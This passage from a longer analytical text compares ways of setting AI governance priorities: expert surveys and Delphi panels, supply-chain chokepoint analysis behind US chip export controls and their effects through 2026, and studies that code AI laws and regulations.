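The top 15 or so goals also included greater liability for AI companies whose products cause harm, more government spending on safety research, and a norm against publishing every research result immediately. Respondents disliked the idea of more US or UK government spending on general AI research and development. Rethink Priorities had expected this. It had included a few goals it thought were bad, partly because some people were pursuing them to reduce extreme risks and it wanted to be able to show them that most of the field disagreed.

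The list left out most of the goals that Rethink Priorities considered bad, as well as field-building and most forecasting work. Aird said there was less need to ask about field-building because a larger and more expert community would obviously be valuable. But a funder with a fixed budget may well have to choose between chip security and training new researchers, and the ranking doesn't help with that choice.

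Scores for a goal typically had a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of about 1.3 points, compared with 2 if respondents had scattered evenly over the seven possible answers. Aird took this as a sign of a fair amount of consensus. Even so, if a goal averaged +1 and its scores roughly followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.3, about one respondent in eight would be worried about funding it. Robustness ratings averaged near the middle of their scale, so many respondents thought more research could change their minds.

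The survey also asked for each respondent's theory of victory. Aird described five that have support in the field, drawing on the answers and on what he knew from elsewhere:

- an international regime that monitors AI development and enforces limits on it
- a coalition led by the United States that uses its geopolitical influence for the same purpose
- leading companies that agree on safety practices among themselves
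- a single company that builds a safe system just powerful enough to help end the period of greatest danger
- a mixture of many partial protections, with no single plan

The same measure can help one of these theories and hinder another. Aird thought the October 2022 US restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China probably helped the prospects of an American-led coalition but harmed those of an international agreement, because they raised tension between the two countries. The survey did not ask respondents to rate each goal separately under each theory, so two people who gave a goal the same score may have had different plans in mind.

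The answers are also old. Aird said they predated ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which affected how much money the field could expect. When interviewed in 2023, he thought respondents would already be keener on making companies and governments more aware of the risks. The median respondent expected transformative AI around 2042. Someone who now expects it much sooner has reason to give a lower rating to goals that need years of preparation, such as a treaty.

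### Broad agreement on what companies should do

GovAI ran a survey the following spring that found much more agreement. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked what companies should do if they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They invited 92 experts from these companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. The median respondent took 11 minutes to complete the survey.

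Respondents rated 50 statements from -2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), and the average rating was 1.39. On average, 85.2 per cent of respondents agreed with a statement and 4.6 per cent disagreed. Support was almost unanimous for assessing risks before releasing a model, testing it for dangerous capabilities and having outsiders audit it. Even the least popular statement, that companies should notify each other before releasing a powerful model, had an average rating slightly above zero.

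Muehlhauser, a named respondent to this survey, reported in 2021 that experienced people agreed on very few goals. His finding is compatible with this survey's results because the surveys asked for different kinds of judgement.

One difference between the surveys is how specific their wording was. One GovAI statement, for example, was that companies should pause development "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected", which people can agree with even if they disagree about what counts as sufficiently dangerous. The statements also did not specify when companies should adopt each practice, so one respondent may have meant immediately and another in five years. Schuett and colleagues suspected that the abstract wording had raised agreement, but they saw this as useful because it could identify practices with broad support, whose details could be worked out later. Some of Rethink Priorities'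 goals were vague too, but picturing $25 million being spent makes a respondent more likely to think about who would get it and what could go wrong.

GovAI's respondents did not have to choose between practices or consider a budget, and the companies would bear most of the expense. Company employees agreed with the statements more than other respondents did on average, but they were less enthusiastic about two that would limit their employers' freedom. They gave an average of 1.4 to pausing after a dangerous finding, against 1.9 among everyone else, and 0.5 to notifying a government before release, against 1.5 among academics. With so few people in each group, neither difference was statistically significant. Rethink Priorities did name a sum, but its respondents could also support every option, since they didn't have to choose between the 53 goals.

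The most important difference is probably how much the answers depend on forecasts. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities is sensible whether transformative AI arrives in 2028 or 2050, and whether one company leads or ten are tied. The case for a treaty depends on how much time there is to negotiate it, whether China would sign, and whether the signatories could detect cheating. The statements that drew the most disagreement in the GovAI survey also depend on the state of competition. About 16 per cent of respondents disagreed that companies should avoid releasing models much more capable than any existing one, and 15 per cent opposed letting rival companies' researchers examine models before release.

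GovAI also asked respondents which practices were missing from its list. They proposed 50 more, only two of which came from more than one person. Some variety was inevitable because the list already included the obvious ideas, but people who approve the same 50 practices may still have quite different priorities.

### The Delphi method and the European panel

In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers, sometimes over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague, and seeing each other's reasons can clear up disagreements that arise only because people read a question differently. Delphi studies traditionally aim for a consensus or a forecast, but a variant called the policy Delphi seeks the full range of opinions on a question with no single correct answer.

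Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, used this variant to study the future of AI governance in Europe. In April 2024 they invited 203 people from EU institutions, universities, think tanks and industry. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second. Twelve took part in both, so the panel had 29 members, about one in seven of those invited. This response rate was much lower than in the other two surveys. The organisers let new members join in the second round and gave them only general findings from the first. This brought in more points of view, but the panel could never revise its answers after seeing the full results. The study is therefore closer to two linked surveys than to a traditional Delphi.

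Enforcement was the clearest priority. When asked what would keep European AI rules effective as the technology changes, 84 per cent of second-round respondents said it was important to give the European AI Office and national authorities enough resources. This option scored 80 points out of 90, followed by updating the rules with 71. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision, came last with 61.

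The panel also rated which stages of an AI system's life the EU should prioritise in future regulation. Computing power and other infrastructure came first with 77 points, just ahead of developing and training models with 76 and design and data collection with 75. Ojanen and colleagues describe computing power as a key lever and bottleneck, but if one respondent had rated it one point lower, it would have tied for first. Model development comes first when stages are ranked by the share of respondents who rated them important, with 79 per cent against 73 for computing power. The evidence supports treating computing power as one of several important targets, but not as the top priority.

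The panel also reached no consensus on whether the EU should proactively regulate infrastructure, computing power and chips. While 58 per cent agreed and 21 per cent disagreed, the level of agreement was below the study's lowest threshold for consensus.

Respondents often wanted things they did not expect to happen. In the first round, 86 per cent thought strong global AI governance by the end of the decade was desirable, but only 28 per cent thought it likely. Knowing both figures is useful to a funder, because a goal with little chance of success would look like a good investment if judged on desirability alone. Answers also depended on the format of the question. Most of the panel rated new ways for citizens to take part in AI governance as highly desirable, but citizen participation came last when the panel ranked it against other priorities.

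### Newer studies of risk and cost

In late 2025, a much larger Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked 272 experts in three rounds to judge 24 risks over the next five years. Here the experts did see each other's ratings and reasons between rounds and could change their own. They expected the most severe harm from AI systems with dangerous capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. They assigned most responsibility for addressing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies such as governments, regulators and standards organisations.

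The experts also gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if organisations and governments carried on as they were. With pragmatic measures to reduce the risks, only five stayed above 10 per cent. This suggests the experts thought such measures could help a good deal. But they were judging risks, and a funder needs to know what a particular grant would change. A severe risk may be a poor target for funding if nobody has a workable project, or if governments are already spending heavily on it.

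*AI Security Priorities* (2026) comes closer to answering that question, but only for the narrower field of AI security. Its organisers interviewed senior experts to find candidate priorities, which 14 people refined and scored in a workshop. Seven others judged how hard each priority would be to put into practice, and the organisers combined the answers to estimate cost-effectiveness. Asking different people about importance and difficulty was sensible, since enthusiasts for a project tend to underestimate how hard it will be. However, the panel was small, and expert guesses about difficulty cannot replace a costed plan.

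### How many independent opinions?

A large number of respondents can make a survey look more reliable than it is. If 107 people judge a goal independently and their scores have a standard deviation of 1.3, the average should be accurate to within about a quarter of a point. But if they have all been persuaded by the same mistaken memo, their errors tend to be in the same direction, and averaging does not remove them.

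Under a standard formula, *n* people whose errors have an average correlation of *r* provide as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* - 1)*r*) independent people. With 107 people and a correlation of 0.1, the result is about nine. Inviting a thousand more people from the same circle would not raise it above ten. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI governance, but there are good reasons to think it is above zero.

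The organisers choose whom to ask, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their list of experts was probably biased towards people they knew. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind and two, including Muehlhauser, worked at Open Philanthropy. Aird, whose own survey had closed a few months earlier, gave feedback on the paper. The two surveys are therefore not fully separate evidence, though none of this is improper and it would be hard to avoid in a field that the podcast's host put at about 200 people.

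People who specialise in a risk are also more likely to take it seriously. Aird's respondents gave a median date of about 2042 for transformative AI. He compared this with a large survey of mainstream machine-learning researchers, who expected a similar milestone around 2060. The specialists may have thought harder about the question, or people who expect powerful AI soon may be more likely to enter the field. Both are probably true to some extent, but a survey of specialists alone cannot show how much each contributes to the difference.

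A financial interest in the results can have a similar effect. Rethink Priorities asked people what the field's largest philanthropic funder should pay for, and some of them presumably worked on the goals they were rating. A chip security researcher, for example, knows the subject better than most people but also stands to benefit if it is funded.

Deference is harder to detect. If one person studies a goal for a year and finds it promising, and 50 colleagues adopt that conclusion on trust, a survey will count 51 favourable opinions based on one investigation. Aird recalled that senior AI strategy specialists at a closed conference in September 2022 were already enthusiastic about work on computing hardware. He fairly took this as a reason to doubt that the American export controls of the following month had caused the enthusiasm in the survey, but it also suggests that at least some respondents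 had recently heard the same arguments from the same people.

A Delphi study only partly solves this problem. Anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with a prominent panellist, but it doesn't change the views panellists held before the study began. Showing people each other's answers also makes later rounds less independent than the first. A simple improvement would be to ask respondents whether they had studied each goal themselves or were relying on someone else's judgement, and to report the two groups separately.

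Comparing panels from different circles also helps. The European study had EU research funding and few industry respondents, and several members said they worried more about near-term harm to society than about existential risk. Its respondents still rated computing power as important, as Rethink Priorities' respondents did, and agreement between such different groups is better evidence than many more answers from either one. The two panels seem further apart on the role of companies. Better coordination between leading companies was one of the top goals in the 2022 survey, and Aird explained its appeal partly as a step towards self-regulation, whereas 80 per cent of the European respondents rejected continued reliance on self-regulation by industry. The questions differed, and someone could want both coordination between companies and binding law. But a funder who had seen only one of these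 surveys would have a misleading idea of what experts think.

### Polling experts or reasoning back from ends

A more basic objection is that polling is the wrong way to find goals. In an online discussion of which AI governance work is worth doing, one critic argued that researchers should instead start from the outcome they want, such as humanity surviving the arrival of advanced AI, and work backwards to what would have to happen first. They should look for the main barriers, ask others to look for flaws in their ideas, and gather information widely about the available options. The aim is to find valuable goals and obstacles that nobody has yet noticed, which the critic thought a survey with a fixed list was badly suited to do. The critic accepted that surveys can still let everyone in a field know what the others think.

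Rethink Priorities had fairly modest hopes for its survey, which were to broaden the range of options that people could easily consider and to help direct further work on which goals deserve attention. The survey also asked respondents to suggest goals that weren't on its list, and they proposed organisations that audit AI companies from outside, slower progress in AI capabilities, and exercises to anticipate how AI might develop, among others. Aird found these suggestions typically vaguer than the listed goals, which supports the critic's doubt that a questionnaire will produce a new and well-developed idea.

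The two approaches are more compatible than the objection suggests. In the interview with Hear This Idea, Aird himself recommended reasoning backwards from theories of victory to the goals each one requires, and then to concrete actions. A survey can show where that reasoning is most needed. If respondents like a goal and are confident about it, researchers can work on how to achieve it. If respondents are sharply divided, Aird suggested using interviews and debates to find out why they disagree. If most are unsure, someone needs to study whether the goal is a good one.

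The critic is right about the average scores, however. A goal can average +2 because many people have checked a strong argument for it or because many have repeated a weak one, so a funder needs to see the argument before acting on the score. For the computing hardware goals, much of that argument depends on facts that researchers can check without a survey, such as who makes the chips and whether buyers could get them elsewhere.

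## Supply-chain analysis: where physical control is concentrated

Supply-chain researchers look for chokepoints, which are steps controlled by so few suppliers that all later production steps would stop if those suppliers refused to sell. Specialists who see computing power as a strong lever for governing AI mostly assume that AI chips depend on several chokepoints. Anyone can check that assumption against company accounts, market research and the technical requirements of chipmaking.

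Two CSET reports from January 2021 are the founding examples of supply-chain analysis in AI governance. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) mapped the industry, and *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) used that map to recommend export controls on China.

### How to find a chokepoint

Making a single chip often takes more than 1,000 steps and 70 or more border crossings. Khan and colleagues grouped the steps into sectors such as design, fabrication, equipment and materials, then divided the sectors into dozens of products. For each product they recorded the market size, the leading firms and their home countries, and what Chinese firms could make. Most of the figures are for 2019.

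They called a product a chokepoint if advanced chips needed it, only the United States and its allies made it, and Chinese firms had little or no ability to make it. Chokepoints were therefore defined relative to China. Khan then asked which governments would have to act together to cut off supply, and how long China would need to develop a replacement.

Revenue is a poor guide to which steps matter for control. Chip-design software accounted for only 1.5 per cent of the industry's value, but American firms had 96 per cent of that market, and nobody else sold tools that could fully design an advanced chip. Assembling, testing and packaging finished chips accounted for 9.6 per cent, but this work is labour-intensive and comparatively easy to enter, and China was already good at it.

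The map assigns firms to countries by headquarters, which is one of its weaknesses. Foreign companies owned more than 40 per cent of the chip production capacity in China, so a count by location would give quite a different picture of who controls the factories.

### From Zeiss to TSMC

The most important chokepoint in both reports is lithography, the step that draws circuits. A factory builds a chip in layers, of which there may be dozens. For each layer, one tool deposits a film on a silicon wafer and another coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A scanner projects light through a photomask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern, and the light dissolves parts of the photoresist. Etching tools then carve the pattern into the film underneath. Shorter wavelengths of light allow finer patterns.

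ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Immersion scanners, the next best kind, use light of 193 nanometres. Each EUV scanner contains about 100,000 parts, some of them very hard to obtain elsewhere, such as the optics supplied by the German company Carl Zeiss. Khan wanted the United States and Germany to control exports of mirrors, light sources and laser amplifiers as well, because a Chinese firm trying to build its own scanner would need them.

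ASML's most advanced machines go to very few customers. TSMC, Samsung and Intel had nearly all the world's capacity to make the most advanced logic chips, which perform calculations. TSMC alone had 54 per cent of the market for making logic chips to other firms' designs. Nvidia and AMD design chips but own no factories, so they depend on such manufacturers. The table shows part of the chain as Khan and colleagues described it.

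| Product or step | Leading firms | Market in 2019 | Chinese firms' position |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | ASML | $3.1 billion | No capability |
| Immersion scanners | ASML, Nikon | $5.8 billion | None on sale, one in development |
| Tools that apply and develop photoresist | Tokyo Electron, Screen | $2.1 billion | 0.7 per cent, older types only |
| Design of standalone graphics processors | Nvidia, AMD | $11.9 billion | Under 1 per cent |

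Immersion scanners are a partial substitute for EUV scanners, so ASML's monopoly on EUV is an imperfect chokepoint. Immersion scanners can make chips at the 7-nanometre node, one generation of manufacturing technology behind the best chips of 2020 (smaller numbers mean newer generations). The Dutch government stopped ASML from sending EUV scanners to China in 2019, and Khan wanted the Netherlands and Japan to restrict immersion scanners too. By the report's estimates, if controls blocked only 5-nanometre production, the best chips China could make would be less than twice as costly to use as the state of the art. If controls blocked production at 16 nanometres and below, they would be five times more costly.

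Khan expected China to need at least a decade to develop commercial EUV scanners and thought it might never succeed. A Shanghai firm was planning an immersion scanner, but turning a prototype into a fast, reliable machine can take years, and no factory was yet using even the firm's older models for mass production. Refusing to sell scanners also takes effect more slowly than refusing to sell photoresist, because a factory can run its existing scanners for years but has to keep buying photoresist.

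### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in a market:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage shares. It runs from close to zero for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. *Advanced AI Governance* lists shares for DRAM, the chips that hold data while a computer is running: 44 per cent for Samsung, 27 for SK Hynix and 22 for Micron. The squares of these shares add up to 3,149, and the remaining 7 per cent of the market can add at most 49. The US government's 2023 merger guidelines class any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The DRAM market is about as concentrated as one with three equal firms, which would score 3,333.

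For export controls, it often makes more sense to calculate the index by country, because one government could order all the firms in its country to stop selling. The four largest design software firms had shares of 37, 25, 15 and 13 per cent, which give an index of about 2,400, lower than for memory. But all four were American, and calculating by country, the US share of 96 per cent gives an index of more than 9,200.

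The index also doesn't show how long a position will last. Chinese firms had less than 1 per cent of the DRAM market in 2019, but Khan and colleagues thought memory design was unlikely to remain a major chokepoint, because memory chips are fairly standardised and their makers compete mostly on price. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT now aims for 30 per cent of the market by 2030, according to a headline in Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures'*. It may miss that target, but an analyst who looked only at the index would not have expected a new competitor.

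An error is harder to notice when market shares cover the wrong product category. The graphics processor shares in *Advanced AI Governance* include basic PC graphics, which puts Intel well ahead of Nvidia and gives a concentration index of about 4,570. In early 2021, Intel was still developing a standalone graphics processor. Khan counts only standalone processors, with Nvidia at 73 per cent and AMD at 27, which gives an index of about 6,060.

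Even that market includes cards for computer games. For AI accelerators, the chips used to train and run AI models, the investment bank Mizuho Securities estimated Nvidia's 2024 share at between 70 and 95 per cent. Such estimates depend on whether they include chips that companies like Google design for their own data centres. All of these markets count as highly concentrated, so a researcher who had picked the wrong one could not tell from the index alone.

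### From the map to export controls

Khan argued that the United States and its allies should first slow China's construction of advanced chip factories by refusing to sell it equipment and materials. If that failed, they could restrict design software and licensed chip designs. Success would leave China dependent on imported chips, and exporters could then refuse to supply military projects or surveillance while selling freely to ordinary businesses.

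The reason for continuing to sell was partly commercial. China's private sector spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, compared with roughly $15 billion a year in state support for China's own industry. These sales would help foreign firms stay ahead. Khan also advised against acting alone where other countries made equivalent products, because Chinese customers would switch suppliers.

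On 7 October 2022 the US government restricted exports of both chips and chipmaking equipment to China. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said the aim was to limit China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture advanced chips critical for military advantage. *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* (War on the Rocks, 2023) noted that no other country had joined in and urged officials to bring other producers along. The equipment controls resembled the CSET plan, but the broad limits on chip sales and the lack of partners went against it.

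The evidence that CSET's research influenced the controls is circumstantial. The reports were published before the controls and covered much of the same material. Khan hoped to inform officials, and told the website China Tech Threat, in *Summarizing CSET on Security Without Collateral Damage*, that they needed to understand supply chains to target controls well. Muehlhauser counted the two reports among the research he had found most informative, so they reached the field's main funder. But officials already knew about this kind of leverage. In 2020 the United States had stopped foreign factories from using American equipment to make chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, without a licence, and TSMC complied. As with Carter's report on the Soviet arsenal, the research may have improved a policy that was coming anyway. Proving even that would require drafts, meeting records or testimony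 from the officials involved.

The government tightened the controls in October 2023 and again in December 2024. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that the December 2024 round covered more chipmaking equipment, more goods made outside the United States, and high-bandwidth memory. This memory is stacked DRAM that supplies data to AI chips very quickly. The 2021 list of chokepoints was right about lithography but omitted high-bandwidth memory, which AI developers would soon need in huge quantities.

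### Reversals, rented chips and smuggling

In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind its best. The Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case the following month. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), a seller could ship China no more than half as many chips as it sold for use in the United States, where the chips also had to pass independent tests. By 11 May the department had approved sales of 879,868 chips from Nvidia and AMD, although the companies had asked for more than 3.4 million. These figures come from a congressional committee, as reported by the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh in *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026).

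This time the obstacle was the Chinese government, which restricted imports to encourage companies to use domestic chips. About 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them, but gave no reason. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET said that China had largely refused deliveries even before then, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). China had still accepted some, since Nvidia had just reported quarterly sales to China of $2.4 billion for the H200 and related products.

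Chinese companies had meanwhile found another way to use American chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as demand in China collapsed. Data centres there rented computing power to Chinese customers, who apparently broke no rule as long as the chips stayed abroad. Khan described this gap in 2021 and proposed that cloud companies check the identity of large customers. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that remote access could account for a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

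The Commerce Department issued a rule against such rentals on 16 November 2026, described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China or certain other countries more computing power than the equivalent of roughly 760 H200s. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The rule regulates what buyers do with the hardware, so the department does not have to argue that access to a computer is itself an export. Having to argue this was the legal difficulty with its June order on Anthropic's models.

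It is too early to judge the new rule. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so their deadline is mid-February 2027. The department also maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023, which surprised many of the companies involved.

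Smuggling is harder to measure than renting. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* reports a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models that suggest they were trained on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. If the finding is right, the controls did not keep the best hardware from China's best developers. But such patterns can at most identify the type of chip, not whether it was smuggled into China or rented in Malaysia.

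### Did the controls work?

The best evidence that the controls worked is how hard Chinese companies tried to get round them. Companies with enough good domestic chips would have little reason to rent foreign ones or seek permission to import older ones. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China". Huawei's Ascend 910C, a leading Chinese AI chip, still performed worse than Nvidia's products at the time of the H200 decision. Nvidia also seems to have lost less from the controls than Khan feared American chipmakers would lose from broad chip restrictions. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by at least $44 billion in the following year. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, replied that unmet demand for newer chips would make up the difference. Kress had an interest in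 reassuring investors, but advanced chips were in fact in short supply.

Critics answer that the controls gave China a reason to stop buying American technology. An analysis in The Republic of Agora (2024) argues that broad, unilateral US controls "turbocharged" China's efforts to replace American chipmaking tools with its own and those of other countries. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Chinese firms worked harder on AI chips after 2022, and that US officials allowed H200 sales partly to slow that work. China has since made substitution compulsory in some cases. The Straits Times' *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce* (2026) lists a ban on foreign AI chips in new data centres that receive state money, and a requirement that chipmakers buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers.

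Some of this would have happened without the controls, since China was subsidising its chip industry heavily long before 2022. The H200 episode is better evidence for the critics. When the United States offered to sell chips to China again, China restricted purchases, as one might expect from a buyer that had been cut off once and doubted that supply would last. China might have done this anyway to protect its chipmakers, but the offer did not restore its earlier dependence on American chips. Khan's idea of withholding chipmaking tools while selling chips might have worked better in 2021, before Chinese companies had been cut off.

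Both sides may be right about different periods. The controls probably left Chinese developers with less computing power in the short run, but they will probably also make China self-sufficient sooner. The shortage matters more if transformative AI arrives within a few years, and the new Chinese suppliers matter more if it arrives in the 2040s. The equipment controls look more durable than the chip controls because chips are easy to rent or smuggle, whereas lithography scanners fill rooms and usually need the maker's help to install. China's new chip factories will also need foreign tools until domestic ones are good enough.

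### Chokepoints in Chinese hands

Finding a chokepoint shows who could act but not whether acting would help, and using it gives everyone who depends on it a reason to remove it. China has had the same experience with rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and some steps of chipmaking. Khan notes that after China briefly cut exports in 2010, other countries opened mines and its share of world mining fell from 97 to 71 per cent by 2018. But China still refined virtually all of the world's output, including ore from California. When it restricted exports again in 2025, American carmakers' supply chains had shortages within weeks. Analysts quoted in NDTV's *Under Cover Of Trade Truce With Trump, China Expands Economic Pressure Toolkit* (2026) think this helped persuade Trump to negotiate.

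Khan considered such retaliation in 2021 and rated the danger from gallium, a metal used in some specialised chips, as only moderate, because the United States got about half its gallium from China and producers elsewhere had room to expand. In December 2024, China responded to the tighter chip controls by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It suspended the ban a year later as part of a trade truce. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs until 27 January 2027, and that China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium.

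The share of American imports was probably the wrong figure to use, because a supplier in another country may itself depend on Chinese gallium. Producers elsewhere may still expand as the report predicted, but in the meantime China can use the shortage to bargain. The report's table of raw materials covers only American imports, but the plan also depended on Japanese, Dutch and German equipment makers, whose governments would want to know what China could withhold from them before agreeing to take part.

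## Documents and interviews: what institutions can do and who uses that power

A government can use a chokepoint only if some official has the legal authority to act and is willing to use it. Laws, regulations and guidance are the best evidence of that authority. Researchers usually have to ask people who work in the institutions whether officials are willing to act and what staff and money they have to do it.

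Researchers who code documents collect the relevant texts, define categories, sort the texts into them and count how many fall into each. This method suits a field whose texts are mostly public but too numerous for one person to read. Another team can also repeat the count.

### Coding a thousand documents

Mylius, Slattery and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 950 documents by the risks, sectors and actors they cover (*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2025). The project was a joint pilot by CSET and the MIT AI Risk Initiative. The documents came from AGORA, CSET's archive of laws, regulations, standards and similar texts that deal directly with AI. Most of them come from the US federal government.

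*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) sets out the project's scoring rules. The model gives each document a score from 1 to 3 for each of 24 risks and 14 sectors of the economy. A document gets 1 if it does not mention a risk, 2 if it mentions the risk briefly without specific measures, and 3 if it describes measures in detail, which usually takes at least a paragraph. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, a website that presents the results, the model also recorded who proposed each document, who must comply with it, who enforces it and who monitors its effects.

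The team chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents, according to CSET's summary of *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. Six documents is a small sample. If a model misreads one document in twenty, a sample that size has only about a one-in-four chance of including one it misreads. The MIT AI Risk Initiative is still working on a systematic validation and relies on spot checks for now.

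At least one error affected the main results. The pilot listed governance failure among the three most covered risks, along with security weaknesses in AI systems and lack of transparency. Under the scoring rules, a document covers governance failure only if it describes how governance might fail. But the model tended to count any language about governance as coverage, and such language is common in an archive of governance documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now warns readers not to rely on that finding.

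The bottom of the ranking is probably more reliable, because a model that overstates coverage is unlikely to have missed much. The least covered risks in the pilot were the welfare and rights of AI systems, harm from interactions between AI systems, and the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort. Among sectors, public administration, scientific research and national security had the most coverage, and hospitality, the arts and real estate had the least. National security's high position partly reflects how Congress legislates. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* reports that most of the 147 AI-related laws Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025 came from its annual defence authorisation acts.

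Counting texts also overstates the number of rules in force. The MIT AI Risk Initiative classifies most of the archive as hard law, meaning legally binding obligations, but only 43 per cent of those documents have been enacted. Another 46 per cent are defunct, and the rest are still proposals. The totals therefore show what legislators have thought worth writing about. Anyone who wants to know what an agency can do today has to filter out the defunct bills first.

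Results also depend on the scoring rules. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* scores texts from 0 to 3 and gives a 3 only to those that include enforcement mechanisms. On this scale, 21 governance instruments averaged 0.64 across 29 risks.

Hung and colleagues asked whether federal attention matches expert opinion about where the dangers are. They compared 684 federal documents with expert ratings of how vulnerable each sector is to each risk, taken from Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study. Suppose the experts rate healthcare's vulnerability to some risk at 4 out of 5, which converts to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. If 30 per cent of the documents that mention the risk also mention healthcare, the gap is 0.75 - 0.30 = 0.45. To get each sector's score, Hung and colleagues squared the gaps for all 24 risks, averaged them and took the square root, which gives large gaps extra weight. Squaring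 also removes minus signs, so coverage that exceeds the experts' rating can raise a sector's score too, although most gaps are positive.

Finance and healthcare received less attention than public administration or national security, even though the experts considered them highly vulnerable. Banks and hospitals have to obey many laws that never mention AI, and AGORA typically leaves such laws out, so Hung and colleagues do not conclude that these sectors lack protection.

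### Twenty jurisdictions, one provision at a time

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, read far fewer texts, but more closely. General-purpose AI means models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. In the paper, a "middle power" is a jurisdiction that matters as a market or rule-maker but has no company at the frontier of AI development, so it has to govern models that foreign companies build. The sample is the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, including France, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and Taiwan. The team chose them partly for regional spread and partly for the languages it could read, so the percentages do not describe middle powers in general.

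Five researchers analysed individual provisions, each usually one section of a law, guideline or strategy. They looked for provisions in four areas: assessing risks to a whole sector or society, testing models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded who has each duty, whether it is binding and what happens to those who ignore it. A language model helped extract about four-fifths of the records, and a researcher checked every one against the original text.

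When a completed search found nothing in one of the areas, the researchers recorded a confirmed absence. This is better evidence than a blank cell, which may only mean that nobody looked. Local experts then checked the findings, in interviews for Canada, Chile and Japan and in writing for the other 17 jurisdictions.

The researchers found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Eleven jurisdictions had provisions in all four areas, but only 22 per cent of all provisions were binding, and more than half of those were in the EU and Brazil. The number of provisions a jurisdiction had was a poor guide to how many were binding. The United Kingdom had 44, more than almost any other jurisdiction, but only 12 were binding. Those 12 were in two laws, one on online safety and one on crime and policing, and none placed any obligation on developers of general-purpose models.

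Provisions on testing applied almost equally often to companies that deploy AI (43) and companies that provide it (40). The MIT AI Risk Initiative found a similar balance in its mostly American archive and took this as a sign that governments hold developers and deployers about equally responsible. That may be true of what governments write, but few of the duties on developers are legally binding. By Schwab and colleagues' detailed count, only two binding provisions, one in the EU and one in South Korea, require the company that built a model to evaluate it. In their abstract, they count only the EU provision.

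The study also recorded 144 public bodies with some role in governing AI, of which 48 per cent had enforcement powers. Most of these were older bodies such as ministries and financial regulators. Of the 31 created specifically for AI, only four had such powers, and one of those is still only a proposal in a Kenyan bill.

The EU's strong showing calls for caution. Schwab and colleagues built their categories partly from the EU's AI Act, so the EU was likely to cover them well.

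### Asking the people in charge

For *Levers of Power in the Field of AI*, Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues (2025) sent personalised questionnaires to decision-makers in academia, government, business and civil society. Twelve people took part, all working in North America or Europe. Respondents had to have considerable power over how large groups of people use AI, but the paper does not explain how the researchers found them or how many people declined.

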